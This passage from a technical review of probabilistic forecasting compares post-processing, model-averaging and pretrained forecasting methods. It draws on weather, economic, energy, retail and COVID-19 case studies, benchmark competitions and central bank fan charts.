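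No method was best in every case. For wind speed at held-out stations, a version of EMOS that groups similar stations was best, and it outperformed the simple network on 86% of days.

*Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) calls the need for larger training sets the greatest disadvantage of neural networks. Another problem involves the CRPS correction for ensemble size, described earlier, which assumes that the members are independent draws. A network that adjusts all the members together can break this assumption and get a misleadingly good score.

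Suppose a post-processing method turns three members into −L, 0 and L, where L is very large. For any outcome y between the outer two, the first term of the corrected score is (2L + |y|)/3 and the second is 2L/3, so the score is |y|/3. If y has a standard normal distribution, the score averages 0.27, less than half the 0.56 of the true distribution, even though the ensemble is far too wide. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) reports this kind of failure in practice. A transformer trained on three members achieved a much lower (better) corrected CRPS, although its spread was 2.8 times its error.

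### Stock returns and inflation

Financial records are long enough to show clearly what happens to BMA when no model is true. Geweke and Amisano, whose optimal pool was described earlier, compared six models of the daily return on the S&P 500 share index. The simplest treated returns as independent normal draws, and others were versions of GARCH. They used the log score to evaluate each model's one-day-ahead forecasts for more than 7,000 trading days between 1976 and 2005.

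The optimal pool gave substantial weight to several models, including some that were clearly inferior on their own, whereas BMA put practically all the weight on one. Over 7,000 days, an average log score advantage of only 0.002 per day produces odds of 1.2 million to 1 in favor of the better-scoring model.

If the pool's weights were fitted to the same days used to score it, the pool had an unfair advantage in this test. That advantage is small with six models and thousands of days, but it would be serious with only 80 quarters of inflation data.

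Koop and Korobilis backtested dynamic model averaging for inflation on quarterly US data from 1960 to 2008, at horizons of up to two years. It forecast substantially better than both simple regressions and a single regression with changing coefficients. Most of the weight went to models with only a few of the 14 available predictors, and the useful predictors changed over time. This fits the theory that forgetting helps when the best model changes.

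The choice of test period may partly explain why the flexible inflation model of Lerch and colleagues beat the simple autoregression. Their test began in 1985, after US inflation had become much less volatile, but a model with constant volatility would still have reflected the larger swings of the 1970s.

### The debate over the lower tail of growth

Central banks want warning of recessions, which lie in the lower tail of the distribution of economic growth. *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2019) used quantile regression to forecast US growth one quarter and one year ahead from current growth and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's financial conditions index, which rises when credit becomes scarce and markets turn volatile. In data from 1973 to 2015, the low quantiles fell sharply when financial conditions tightened, while the high quantiles barely moved. Forecasts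 that included the index also did well in a backtest over the later part of the sample.

This pattern looks like a change in the shape of the distribution, but it doesn't require one. Suppose growth is normally distributed, with the following means and standard deviations:

| Financial conditions | Mean | Standard deviation | 5% quantile | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
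| Tight | 1.5 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 5.4 |

The distribution is symmetric in both cases. The fall in the mean and the rise in the spread cancel at the 95% quantile, which does not change, and add up at the 5% quantile, which falls by three points. Adrian and colleagues themselves describe the pattern as a lower mean combined with higher volatility. A forecaster needs to know whether the index predicts anything apart from the mean, early enough to be useful.

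In *When Is Growth at Risk?* (2020), Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues examined many economic and financial variables in 13 advanced economies. Part of their test used only data that a forecaster would have had at the time. They found that the mean of future growth was somewhat predictable, but no variable gave robust and precise warning about the spread, skewness or tails. Financial variables added little to what indicators of real activity already showed.

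*Backtesting Global Growth-at-Risk* (Brownlees and Souza, 2021) compares quantile regressions on financial conditions with a GARCH model that uses only past growth, using data from 24 countries. The two performed about equally well, and GARCH was, if anything, slightly more accurate.

Part of the disagreement comes from how little data there is on recessions. The years from 1993 to 2015 contain 92 quarters but only two US recessions, in 2001 and 2007–09. Even if the quarters were independent, between one and nine outcomes would fall below a correct 5% quantile about 97% of the time. A forecast that understated the risk by half could therefore easily pass. Bad quarters come in clusters, so in effect the test measures whether a method would have warned of 2008.

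The evidence favours sceptics of skewness, because establishing it would take more recessions than any one country has had since 1973. It casts less doubt on the idea that volatility changes. A central bank can reasonably widen the range of its growth forecast in turbulent times, but it has little basis for an elaborate model of the tail.

### Electricity prices, hour by hour

A day-ahead electricity market sets the next day's hourly prices in a single auction, so a forecaster needs 24 distributions at once. In *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*, Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2023) trained networks to output the parameters of either a normal distribution or the four-parameter Johnson's SU. On German prices, their approach significantly outperformed penalized regressions and ordinary networks whose point forecasts they had turned into quantiles. This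 result supports giving the shape of the distribution its own equations, at least for prices, where spikes are common and the record is long.

Positive correlation between the hours makes a daily total less certain and the difference between two prices more certain. Suppose a battery owner plans to buy at noon and sell at seven in the evening, and expects a price difference of 30 euros. Each price has a standard deviation of 20 euros. If the two forecast errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of 28 euros and a 14% chance of being negative. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 13 euros and the chance to below 1%.

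Hirsch tested joint forecasts of all 24 hourly German prices, using the multivariate distributional regression described earlier. One competing model fitted each hour separately and joined the hours with a copula that adapted over time. Another used predictors only for the mean. The best forecasts came from models in which the dependence between hours also varied with predictors such as wind and solar generation. Updating the coefficients each day instead of refitting from scratch made the computation 80 to 400 times faster. This speed matters for trading and also for backtests, since a two-year backtest requires more than 700 fits of every model.

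Such comparisons leave out models that fail to converge, like those that Ciarreta and colleagues dropped. A trader who relies on a flexible model risks having it fail some morning, and an average score over successful fits doesn't include that risk.

The energy crisis of 2021–22 also complicates any test on European prices. If a two-year test contains six months in which errors are five times as large as usual, those six months contribute 63% of the mean CRPS, so the ranking depends mainly on how each method performed during that one event.

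### What a backtest cannot rule out

Weather archives contain the original forecasts, but economic databases usually contain revised figures. The first official estimate of US growth in the last quarter of 2008 was −3.8% at an annual rate, and statisticians later revised it to below −8%. Predictors can also reflect information that was not available at the time. The Chicago index did not exist in 1993, and its designers chose and weighted its components with knowledge of later events.

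Analysts also make choices after seeing results. Raftery and colleagues tried 11 training windows, from 10 to 60 days long, and scored them on the same days they used for the final results. The coverage of the 90% intervals rose with window length and reached exactly 90.0% at 25 days, the length they chose, so the reported coverage partly reflects that choice. Gneiting and colleagues chose a 40-day window for pressure in the same way, but then used the same window for temperature, so the temperature result is somewhat less affected by the choice.

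Lakatos chose a 3,283-day window for the networks by searching over several lengths. The archive begins in January 2007, so a window that long leaves only 2016, the test year, for comparing it with shorter ones.

Choosing a method's settings on the test data matters more when its scores are sensitive to those settings. Sloughter and colleagues found that windows of 20 to 45 days changed their average errors only in the third decimal place, so their choice of window can't have improved BMA's scores much. The bias grows with the number of options. If 20 equally good methods have independent errors in their average scores, the one with the best score will on average appear 1.9 standard errors better than it is, which is nearly enough to count as statistically significant. Schulz and Lerch avoided this bias by fitting on the years up to 2014, making all their choices on 2015, and using 2016 only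 for the final comparison.

Even if researchers keep training and test data separate, the test is fully independent only for the first study that uses that split. Rasp and Lerch, Schulz and Lerch, and Lakatos all tested on German weather in 2016. Researchers who read the earlier papers start from designs that happened to work in that year, so the test year influences their methods before they fit any models.

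The Pacific Northwest archive has about 550 temperature observations a day, or more than 21,000 over the 39 test days, but they are not independent. Forecast errors at stations in one region tend to have the same sign on the same day. If the correlation between the errors at any two stations were 0.2, a day of observations would give an estimate of the average error only about as precise as one from five independent stations. The full test would then be equivalent to about 200 independent observations, all from one spring. Gneiting and colleagues mention the strong spatial correlation of pressure as a reason not to expect perfectly flat histograms.

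Finally, the forecasting system can change between tests. In an earlier study of the Hungarian ensemble, covering the winter of 2010–11, Baran and colleagues found that BMA worked best without bias correction. By 2012 the weather service had improved the ensemble so that its range contained 60% of temperatures instead of 46%, but the ensemble had also acquired a slight bias. In the later backtest, BMA without bias correction ranked last among the methods.

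## What competitions and shared benchmarks show

A researcher running a backtest already has the outcomes and can adjust a method until it does well on them. In a competition, the organiser withholds the outcomes until the entrants have submitted their forecasts. Each method also has a team that wants it to win, whereas a researcher proposing a new method has less reason to tune its rivals. In *Global energy forecasting competitions*, a 2014 post on R-bloggers, Rob Hyndman argued that without such head-to-head tests it is not always clear which methods are good and which to discard.

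Competitions sometimes score forecasts against outcomes that have already occurred but are hidden from entrants. Entrants in the 2014 energy competition had to forecast electricity demand for 2011, so the test depended on their not finding the data elsewhere.

Competition rules can also reward worse forecasts, even if the score is proper. *Quantile combination for the EEM20 wind power forecasting competition* (Browell et al., 2020) describes a contest with six tasks in which only each entrant's best five scores counted. Suppose a cautious entrant has a loss of 1 in every task, while an overconfident one has 0.9 in five tasks and 3 in the sixth. The overconfident entrant has a higher average loss over all six tasks, 1.25 compared with 1, but wins under this rule because its best five losses average 0.9.

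### GEFCom2014

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom2014) had separate tracks for electricity load (demand), electricity prices, wind power and solar power. *Probabilistic energy forecasting* (Hong, Pinson and colleagues, 2016) reports 581 participants from 61 countries. Entrants submitted 99 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for each hour, and the organisers scored them by average pinball loss.

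In the load track, entrants forecast the hourly load of an anonymous US utility for the next month. They had 69 months of load data and 117 months of weather records, but no temperature forecasts, so they had to forecast the temperature first. In the price track, entrants forecast the 24 hourly prices of a single day.

The final ranking did not use the plain average loss. *Creating Probabilistic Forecasts from Arbitrary Deterministic Forecasts using Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* explains that the organisers took the percentage improvement over a benchmark in each of the last 12 tasks and weighted it by the task's number, so the twelfth task counted 12 times as much as the first. *Probabilistic energy forecasting through quantile regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2024) lists the losses for each task, which give the following averages:

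| | Benchmark | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load, average pinball loss | 15.58 | 7.51 | 7.45 |
| Load, weighted improvement | | 50.8% | 49.8% |
| Price, average pinball loss | 19.47 | 2.73 | 2.72 |
| Price, weighted improvement | | 71.7% | 67.7% |

In both tracks, the runner-up had a slightly lower average loss than the winner. In the price track, the runner-up would have come first without task 10, a single day on which the benchmark happened to do well. The winner's loss on that task was 4% higher than the benchmark's, while the runner-up's was 42% higher. One day can affect a ranking this much because skill scores divide by the loss of a reference forecast.

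The large margins over the benchmarks also reflect the weakness of the benchmarks more than the skill of the winners. *Lasso estimation for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting* (2016) reports an average loss of 8.05 for a simple regression over 12 months of the competition's load data. If these are the months scored in the competition, the winner beat this regression by about 7%, compared with 52% for the benchmark. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the winner because the outcomes were public by 2016. The same regression had a loss of 8.32 when fitted to five years of data, and an entrant in 2014 would have had to choose the length of the training period without knowing which would do better.

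### What the energy winners did

The same team from the French utility EDF won both the load and the price tracks, according to the list in Hong (2015), in *Winners Announced for Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014*. Gaillard, Goude and Nédellec (2015), in *Probabilistic load and price forecasting*, describe their main method, which is a form of distributional regression:

1. Fit smooth curves that relate the mean of the outcome to the predictors.
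2. Fit a second set of curves to the squared errors, to estimate how the variance changes.
3. Run a linear quantile regression at each probability level, with the estimated mean and variance as the predictors.

The first two steps handle the nonlinear effects, so the quantile regressions can stay simple.

For prices, the team also combined many models, including autoregressions, random forests and boosted trees, and updated the weights after each outcome. One of their rules, exponentially weighted aggregation, makes the weight of model k proportional to

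exp(−η × total loss of model k),

where η sets how quickly the weights respond. With the log score as the loss and η = 1, these would be the BMA weights under equal priors. Like BMA, the rule therefore tends to settle on the best single model. Another of their rules, exponential gradient, instead asks how a little more weight on each model would have changed the loss of the combined forecast.

The two rules can react differently to the same outcome. With equal weights, Models A and B have a combined 90% quantile for inflation of 3.46, and inflation turns out to be 2.8. The models' own pinball losses are almost equal, so with η = 1 the first rule leaves Model A's weight at 0.50. The second rule raises it to 0.54, because Model A has the lower quantile and giving it more weight would have brought the combined quantile closer to the outcome.

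Other successful load entries built their distributions more simply. The runner-up, another EDF team, simulated temperatures, fed them into a load regression, and added resampled past errors (*GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting using time series and semi-parametric regression models*). The third- and fourth-placed teams combined forecasts, and the fourth used different weights for different parts of the month.

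A general method could also compete with specialised ones. Juban, Ohlsson and colleagues (2016) used multiple quantile regression, with a simple neural network to capture nonlinear effects. Their team is listed among the five winners in the price, wind and solar tracks.

Forecasts scored after a competition's outcomes are public are ordinary backtests. *Creating Probabilistic Forecasts from Arbitrary Deterministic Forecasts using Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) applies one neural method to six different point forecasts and compares the results with the entries in the 2014 competition's price track. The best of the six versions would have placed third and the worst ninth, but a team competing in 2014 would have had to choose one before the outcomes were known.

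### The M5 uncertainty track

The M5 competition ran from March to June 2020 and used sales data from the US retailer Walmart. Entrants in its uncertainty track forecast nine quantiles of daily sales for the next 28 days: the median and the ends of the central 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021) reports 42,840 series. These ranged from single products in single stores to Walmart's total sales in the data.

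The score was again based on the pinball loss. The organisers divided each series' loss by the average size of its past day-to-day changes. Entrants knew this divisor in advance, so the scaling did not distort their incentives as the GEFCom2014 ranking could. The organisers also gave more weight to series with higher revenue, and the same total weight to each of the 12 levels of aggregation. The supply-chain software company Lokad points out that the product-store series therefore counted for only about 8% of the score, although they made up about three quarters of all series.

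Gradient-boosted trees dominated the top ranks of the M5 competition. This method adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the winning teams used existing software without changing the algorithm. Their choice of predictors, tuning and combination of several models decided the ranking. The winners of the previous competition, M4, had relied on neural networks.

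Neural networks needed more care to perform well. Januschowski and colleagues tried DeepAR, a network that outputs the parameters of a distribution, on the Walmart data. Its forecasts were poor with the default Student's t distribution but much better with a negative binomial distribution, which is made for counts. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) describes the third-placed entry, which combined the two methods.

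**A distribution for slow-selling products.** The best forecasts for single products in single stores came from the team in sixth place overall. De Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021), in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, used no machine learning. They modelled sales on day t with a negative binomial distribution whose mean is zₜ × lₜ. The factor lₜ describes the season, the day of the week and special events, including the days on which poorer households receive food assistance. The level zₜ follows the product's recent sales:

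zₜ₊₁ = α × yₜ/lₜ + (1 − α) × zₜ.

Suppose the level is 2, today's factor is 1.5, α is 0.1, and the store sells 6 units. Dividing sales by today's factor gives 4 units, so the level rises to 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2. If tomorrow's factor is 1, the mean forecast is 2.2 units. A Poisson distribution, the simplest one for counts, has a variance equal to its mean and gives an 11% chance of no sales. A negative binomial distribution with the same mean and twice the variance gives a 22% chance. The difference matters because 73% of the product-store series were intermittent, meaning they had many days with no sales.

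The team then simulated 10,000 sales paths for each product. To forecast a product's total sales across stores, they added up the paths as if the stores were independent. This understates the uncertainty in the total if sales at different stores tend to rise and fall together.

Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, argues that most popular entries, including those based on boosted trees, used training objectives unsuited to frequent zeros and highly variable counts. Ziel recommends GAMLSS with a distribution such as the negative binomial. De Rezende and colleagues' result supports this advice for individual products but not for the whole competition, because boosted trees won and most of the score came from larger totals, for which zeros matter little.

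The broad success of boosted trees is better evidence than the order of the top six teams. According to Lokad, where de Rezende and colleagues had worked, the top six of the 909 teams were very close, and the winner was only a few percent ahead. If all 909 teams had equal skill and independent errors in their average scores, the best would still appear about 3.2 standard errors better than average. All the series covered the same 28 days, and many were totals of others, so the test contained much less information than 42,840 independent series would.

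Results from a later competition, the Water Supply Forecast Rodeo, suggest that such rankings reflect some lasting skill. Entrants first forecast historical data and then entered further stages, all scored by average pinball loss. According to the organiser, DrivenData, every winner of the historical stage also won a prize later.

### Pretrained time series models

M5 and GEFCom2014 both took place before pretrained time series models became common. A conventional model is trained on the series it will forecast, or on a collection of similar ones. A pretrained model, also called a foundation model, is trained once on a very large and varied collection. It can then forecast a new series from its recent values without any further fitting, which is called zero-shot forecasting.

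Besher and colleagues describe how the leading models express uncertainty:

| Model | Developer | Form of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 21 quantiles |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Google | Quantiles, from an optional extra output |
| TiRex | NXAI | Nine quantiles, from 10% to 90% |
| Moirai | Salesforce | A mixture of normal, Student's t, log-normal and negative binomial distributions |

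Giving a forecast as a set of quantiles limits what a user can read from it. TiRex gives an 80% interval directly, but a 95% interval requires an assumption about the tails. For the newspaper seller's 75% quantile, the user has to interpolate between the 70% and 80% quantiles. Separate quantiles for each period also leave out the correlation between periods. The original Chronos generated whole paths by repeated sampling, which preserves this correlation but takes more computing time.

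Moirai's mixture comes from a single network, so it is not model averaging. Because the mixture's components vary, Moirai can use a count distribution for one series and a heavy-tailed distribution for another.

### Are pretrained models calibrated?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared five pretrained models with two competitive baselines. The pretrained models were consistently better calibrated and were not generally overconfident or underconfident, whereas other deep learning models are often overconfident. Besher and colleagues report that calibration varied considerably between models.

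The result can also depend on how the analyst summarizes calibration. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points to the form of the forecast, the horizon and the way of averaging over series as factors. For example, intervals can have correct coverage on average across horizons even when they are too wide one day ahead and too narrow a month ahead.

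Conformal prediction can correct the intervals. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that pretrained models leave more of the user's data for this calibration because they need none for training. A 99% split conformal interval requires at least 99 past errors. With 120 months of data, a conventional model that uses 60 for fitting leaves only 60, while a pretrained model that needs only the first 12 as a starting point leaves 108. The errors of a time series are still rarely exchangeable, which is the usual difficulty with conformal prediction. The survey also lists newer conformal methods that correct bias as outcomes arrive or cover several horizons jointly, but researchers have not yet evaluated them on pretrained models.

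### When the test data were in the training data

When a model is trained on a large share of all public time series, its training data may include the series used to test it, a problem called leakage. The model can then reproduce memorized outcomes, so its score is a poor measure of how well it would forecast the future. The GEFCom2014 and M5 data have been public for years, so a pretrained model's scores on them aren't comparable with the entrants' scores.

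*GIFT-Eval* (2024), a widely used benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, measured the effect of test data leaking into training. It compared the original versions of Moirai, which had seen some of the test series, with new versions trained on data that excluded all of them. Leakage improved the scores in most cases, and by more at longer horizons. This makes sense because recent values are less useful for predicting the distant future, so a memorized outcome helps more there.

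Benchmark designers have tried several safeguards:

- GIFT-Eval provides a training collection of about 230 billion data points, separate from its test set of 177 million, and flags models that may have seen the test data.
- TempusBench uses less common datasets, which are less likely to be in existing training collections.
- Fidel-TS restricts access by drawing its data from live sources.

Neither flagging models nor using uncommon datasets solves the leakage problem permanently. *TS-Arena* (2025) argues that a flag does not show how much leakage raised a model's score, so flagged and unflagged models on the same leaderboard are not comparable. Uncommon datasets can also end up in the next model's training data. TS-Arena instead collects forecasts before the outcomes exist.

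Leakage can occur even when the test series is not in the training data. Suppose a benchmark tests forecasts of airline traffic in March 2020, and the model was trained on hotel bookings and road traffic from the same month. It may have learned that travel collapsed, which nobody could have known when making the forecast. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) criticises benchmark designers for adding safeguards without first analysing the sources and forms of leakage. A high position on a public leaderboard is therefore a reason to try a model, but the user should test it on data from after its training ended.

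### Seventeen methods on three datasets

Besher and colleagues also ran their own comparison of 17 methods, though not every method could handle every dataset. They ran each method once with default settings and made a single forecast per dataset. The table shows the CRPS and the coverage of 95% intervals.

| | Airline passengers | Road traffic | COVID-19 cases in Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of series | 1 | 963 | 11 |
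| Forecast period | 12 months | 24 hours | 30 days |
| Method with the lowest CRPS | TimesFM-2.5 | Quantile regression with a neural network | A version of engression |
| Lowest CRPS | 15.5 | 0.0077 | 42.2 |
| CRPS of TimesFM-2.5 | 15.5 | 0.0098 | 50.3 |
| CRPS of Chronos-2 | 28.9 | 0.0109 | 44.3 |
| Coverage of TimesFM-2.5 | 91.7% | 92.3% | 73.9% |
| Coverage of Chronos-2 | 100% | 99.4% | 98.2% |

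No method was best on every dataset. TimesFM-2.5 did best on the airline series, but its intervals were much too narrow on the COVID-19 data. Chronos-2 had wider intervals on that data and came close to the best CRPS.

The 91.7% coverage on the airline series means that 11 of 12 months fell inside the intervals. Even if the months were independent, intervals with a true coverage of only 80% would contain at least 11 of 12 outcomes 27% of the time. Two other methods also covered exactly 11 months. The series has also been a textbook example for decades, so the pretrained models may well have seen the test year during training.

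On the airline series, the best point forecast and the best distribution came from different methods. K2VAE, a generative network, had the lowest absolute error, 18.0 against 24.2 for TimesFM-2.5. Its intervals contained every outcome, but they were so wide that its CRPS was 46.2, about three times that of TimesFM-2.5.

The ranking for COVID-19 also depended on how the scores were combined across the 11 provinces. Engression had the lowest average CRPS, but Chronos-2 had the better average rank, which is why Besher and colleagues consider it more consistent. However, average ranks can mislead, as mentioned earlier, and the average CRPS depends mostly on the provinces with the most cases, so averaging scaled scores would be safer.

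Zero-shot forecasting did not always save time. For the 963 traffic series, the neural quantile regression took 170 seconds to train and less than one second to forecast. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 needed no training but took 186 and 661 seconds to forecast. A user who forecasts every hour would wait that long each time with the zero-shot models, but could run the trained network many times before refitting it.

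Besher and colleagues call the results illustrative and warn against reading them as a general ranking. The 17 methods did not include BMA or a pool of different kinds of model, although combinations did well in both GEFCom2014 and M5.

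## How published forecasts have performed in real time

Forecasts published before the outcome is known are the hardest to bias, because forecasters cannot tune them to the result and revised data cannot leak into them. Records of these forecasts also reflect practical problems such as faulty data, software errors and teams that stop taking part. Epidemiologists, economists and weather services have all kept such records.

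### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened a public repository for forecasts of COVID-19 cases, hospitalizations and deaths. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from over 90 teams, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week the organisers combined the latest forecasts into an ensemble, which the CDC used in its public statements.

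Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. They included the 28 models with eligible forecasts in at least 60% of the 79 weeks. These models made 556,050 predictions for one to four weeks ahead, each consisting of 23 quantiles.

The score was the weighted interval score (WIS), a weighted average of interval scores that approximates the CRPS. Since the models covered different weeks and places, Cramer and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and set the score of a simple baseline to 1. The baseline's median was the latest week's number of deaths, and its spread came from past weekly changes. A selection of the results for the 50 states:

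| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 46% | 87% |

The ensemble had the best score, 39% better than the baseline's. For a given state and week, it came first less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time, which no other model did. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Its lead over the two best individual models was only 3% to 5%, but a health official in April 2020 could not have known which two models those would be.

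Most of the models were overconfident. Only three of the 28 had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes, and three others had intervals that contained less than 35%. The baseline's coverage was nearly as good as the ensemble's, but its score was much worse. The baseline resembles the climatological forecaster in the earlier simulation, whose forecasts were calibrated but not very informative.

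Errors grew with the horizon. The best average WIS of any model was 24.9 one week ahead and 39.9 four weeks ahead. The baseline's rose faster, from 35.8 to 70.1, so the models improved on it more at four weeks. For most of them, coverage changed little between one and four weeks, so their intervals widened about as fast as their errors grew. A few teams forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. Coverage at these horizons stayed level or fell, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had scores 2.9 to 4 times as high at 20 weeks as at one week. The largest part of the increase came from underprediction, because the forecasts did not allow enough for new waves.

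The ensemble did worst when the trend was changing. It forecast too few deaths while they were rising and too many while they were falling. During the waves in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, they contained at least 95% but were very wide. The ensemble's worst week for forecasting four weeks ahead was in early December 2020, when 15 of the 26 other models did better.

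Cramer and colleagues chose these waves after they had happened, partly because they were severe, so the coverage figures for single waves may make the forecasts look worse than they were. They acknowledge this problem, which is the forecaster's dilemma described earlier.

### When trained weights helped

The Hub's ensemble began as a plain average of the teams' quantiles. In July 2020 the organisers switched to the median because some teams occasionally submitted implausible values. If five teams put the 90% quantile of weekly deaths at 100, 110, 120, 130 and 5,000, for example, the average is 1,092 but the median is 120.

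Would weights based on past performance do better still? Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, describe the Hub's own experiments. Their main trained method took the ten models with the best relative WIS over the last 12 weeks and made the weight of each proportional to

exp(−θ × relative WIS).

With θ = 0 the weights are equal. With θ = 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.6 gets 7.4 times the weight of one at 1.0. The method re-estimated θ each week to give the ensemble the best score over the same 12 weeks, using only the data available at the time. This restriction matters because health departments often revised their counts.

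Ray and colleagues developed the methods on forecasts up to April 2021, fixed their choices on 3 May, and then tested them unchanged until March 2022. Training improved forecasts of both cases and deaths in the development period. In the test period, it still improved death forecasts but made case forecasts much worse. For cases, the average weighted interval score (WIS) of the trained ensembles was more than 2,000 higher than that of the unweighted median, in units of weekly cases per state.

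This result comes from how the individual models behaved. Cases rise before deaths, so a good model of deaths can use case counts to predict a turning point. A few models did this consistently, and the trained ensemble gave them more weight. No comparable signal gives early warning of a rise in cases, and the case models with the best recent record were often just extending the current trend.

In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to subside, and within a few weeks its score was the worst. The trained ensemble gave Karlen-pypm more weight just as its performance deteriorated sharply. The same thing happened with JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave of January 2022. Dynamic model averaging would have had the same difficulty.

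The organisers adopted trained weights for death forecasts in November 2021. In January 2022 they capped each model's weight at 30%, after finding that a cap of 20% or 30% would have greatly improved past case forecasts. That improvement is a backtest result, because they chose the cap after the outcomes were known.

A European hub opened in February 2021 and covered 32 countries. Ray and colleagues applied the methods they had fixed in May to its forecasts, and the trained ensembles did worse than the unweighted median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so in many places the "best ten" included only two or three models. The median again beat the mean. The FluSight comparison described earlier, in which weights based on performance usually beat equal ones, used only teams that had submitted every week. Together these results suggest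 that when the same forecasters take part throughout and differ consistently in skill, weighting improves forecasts by more than the error added by estimating the weights, which the simulations measured.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

Central banks publish forecasts partly to explain their decisions. Continuum Economics' *BoE Forecast Report* dates the Bank of England's first fan charts to 1996. A fan chart shows the most likely path of inflation or growth, surrounded by bands that grow wider and fainter further into the future.

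The Bank built each fan from a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the halves of two bell curves at the most likely value m:

f(y) = 2/(σ₁ + σ₂) × φ((y − m)/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and σ equals σ₁ below m and σ₂ above it. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, chose the central path. The width came from past forecast errors, which the committee adjusted by judgement, and the difference between σ₁ and σ₂ expressed its view of the balance of risks. With m = 2, σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 1.5, the chance of inflation above 2 percent is 60% and the chance of inflation above 3 percent is 30%. The median is 2.3 and the mean 2.4, so one fan contains three different "central" forecasts.

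The fan was also conditional on interest rates following the path that financial markets expected, or staying constant, whether or not the committee believed they would. An outcome outside the bands could therefore mean that the fan was too narrow or that interest rates had taken a different path.

There is little data for testing the calibration of these charts. Four fans a year from 1996 to 2024 make more than 110, but the period contains only 14 non-overlapping two-year stretches. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) judges forecasts by accuracy, bias and efficient use of information. These criteria apply to the central path, so they cannot establish whether the bands had the right width. It finds that the Bank's forecasts over the past decade were at least as accurate as those of the average outside forecaster and several statistical models. *Forecasting for monetary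 policy* (2025) also finds the inflation forecasts accurate by common benchmarks, despite the recent large errors.

The largest of those errors came in late 2022, when inflation reached 11.1%, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021. Even a forecast distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points would have given an error this large a probability of about 1 in 30,000. The Bank attributes around half of the error to the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and most of the rest to other global factors. Its medium-term forecasts were then repeatedly too low, which is harder to attribute to a single shock. A fan chart whose width is based on past errors cannot account for kinds of shock that did not occur in the period those errors cover.

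In July 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. The review came out in April 2024, and the Bank committed itself to all 12 recommendations, including one to eliminate the fan charts (Bank of England, 2024). Bernanke wrote that the charts "have weak conceptual foundations" and attract little public attention (quoted in MNI, *Bernanke review tells BoE to shift to scenario analysis*). He also thought the Bank could convey most of their information more directly. He wanted it to make more use of scenarios, which show what would happen under different assumptions.

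The Bank used to describe its central projection as the committee's "best collective judgement", but now calls it a baseline that a majority of the committee considers reasonable. In April 2026 it published no central forecast, as committee member Alan Taylor points out in his speech *Central reservations* (2026). It gave three scenarios instead, which Reuters (2026) attributes to uncertainty over the war in Iran. In the mildest scenario, inflation peaks a little above 3.5% at the end of 2026 and then falls to just under 2%.

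Scenarios may well explain policy better than a fan chart, but they are harder to evaluate. Unless the Bank of England attaches probabilities to them, there is no predictive distribution, so no proper score or PIT histogram can show afterwards whether the Bank understood the risks. Poor calibration would have been a reason to widen the fans, but Bernanke argued against them on the separate grounds that few people read them and that their foundations are weak.

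### The European Central Bank's survey of forecasters

Since 1999, the European Central Bank has asked professional forecasters every quarter for probabilities of inflation over the coming year, in ranges mostly half a point wide. Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2020), in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, studied 83 of these surveys, up to 2019. None of the 103 forecasters answered every survey. Diebold, Shin and Zhang kept the 18 who never missed more than four in a row and filled the remaining gaps with the average answers of forecasters with similar records. They also added an imaginary nineteenth forecaster who always gives every range the same probability.

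They then computed combinations with weights fitted to the previous 20 quarters. The individual forecasts are thus a real-time record, while the combinations are a backtest. The average log scores, where lower is better, were:

| Forecast | Log score |
|---|---|
| Optimal pool | 1.88 |
| Best past average of up to four forecasters | 1.90 |
| Simple average | 1.98 |
| Best individual | 2.02 |
| Median individual | 2.17 |
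| Worst individual | 2.56 |

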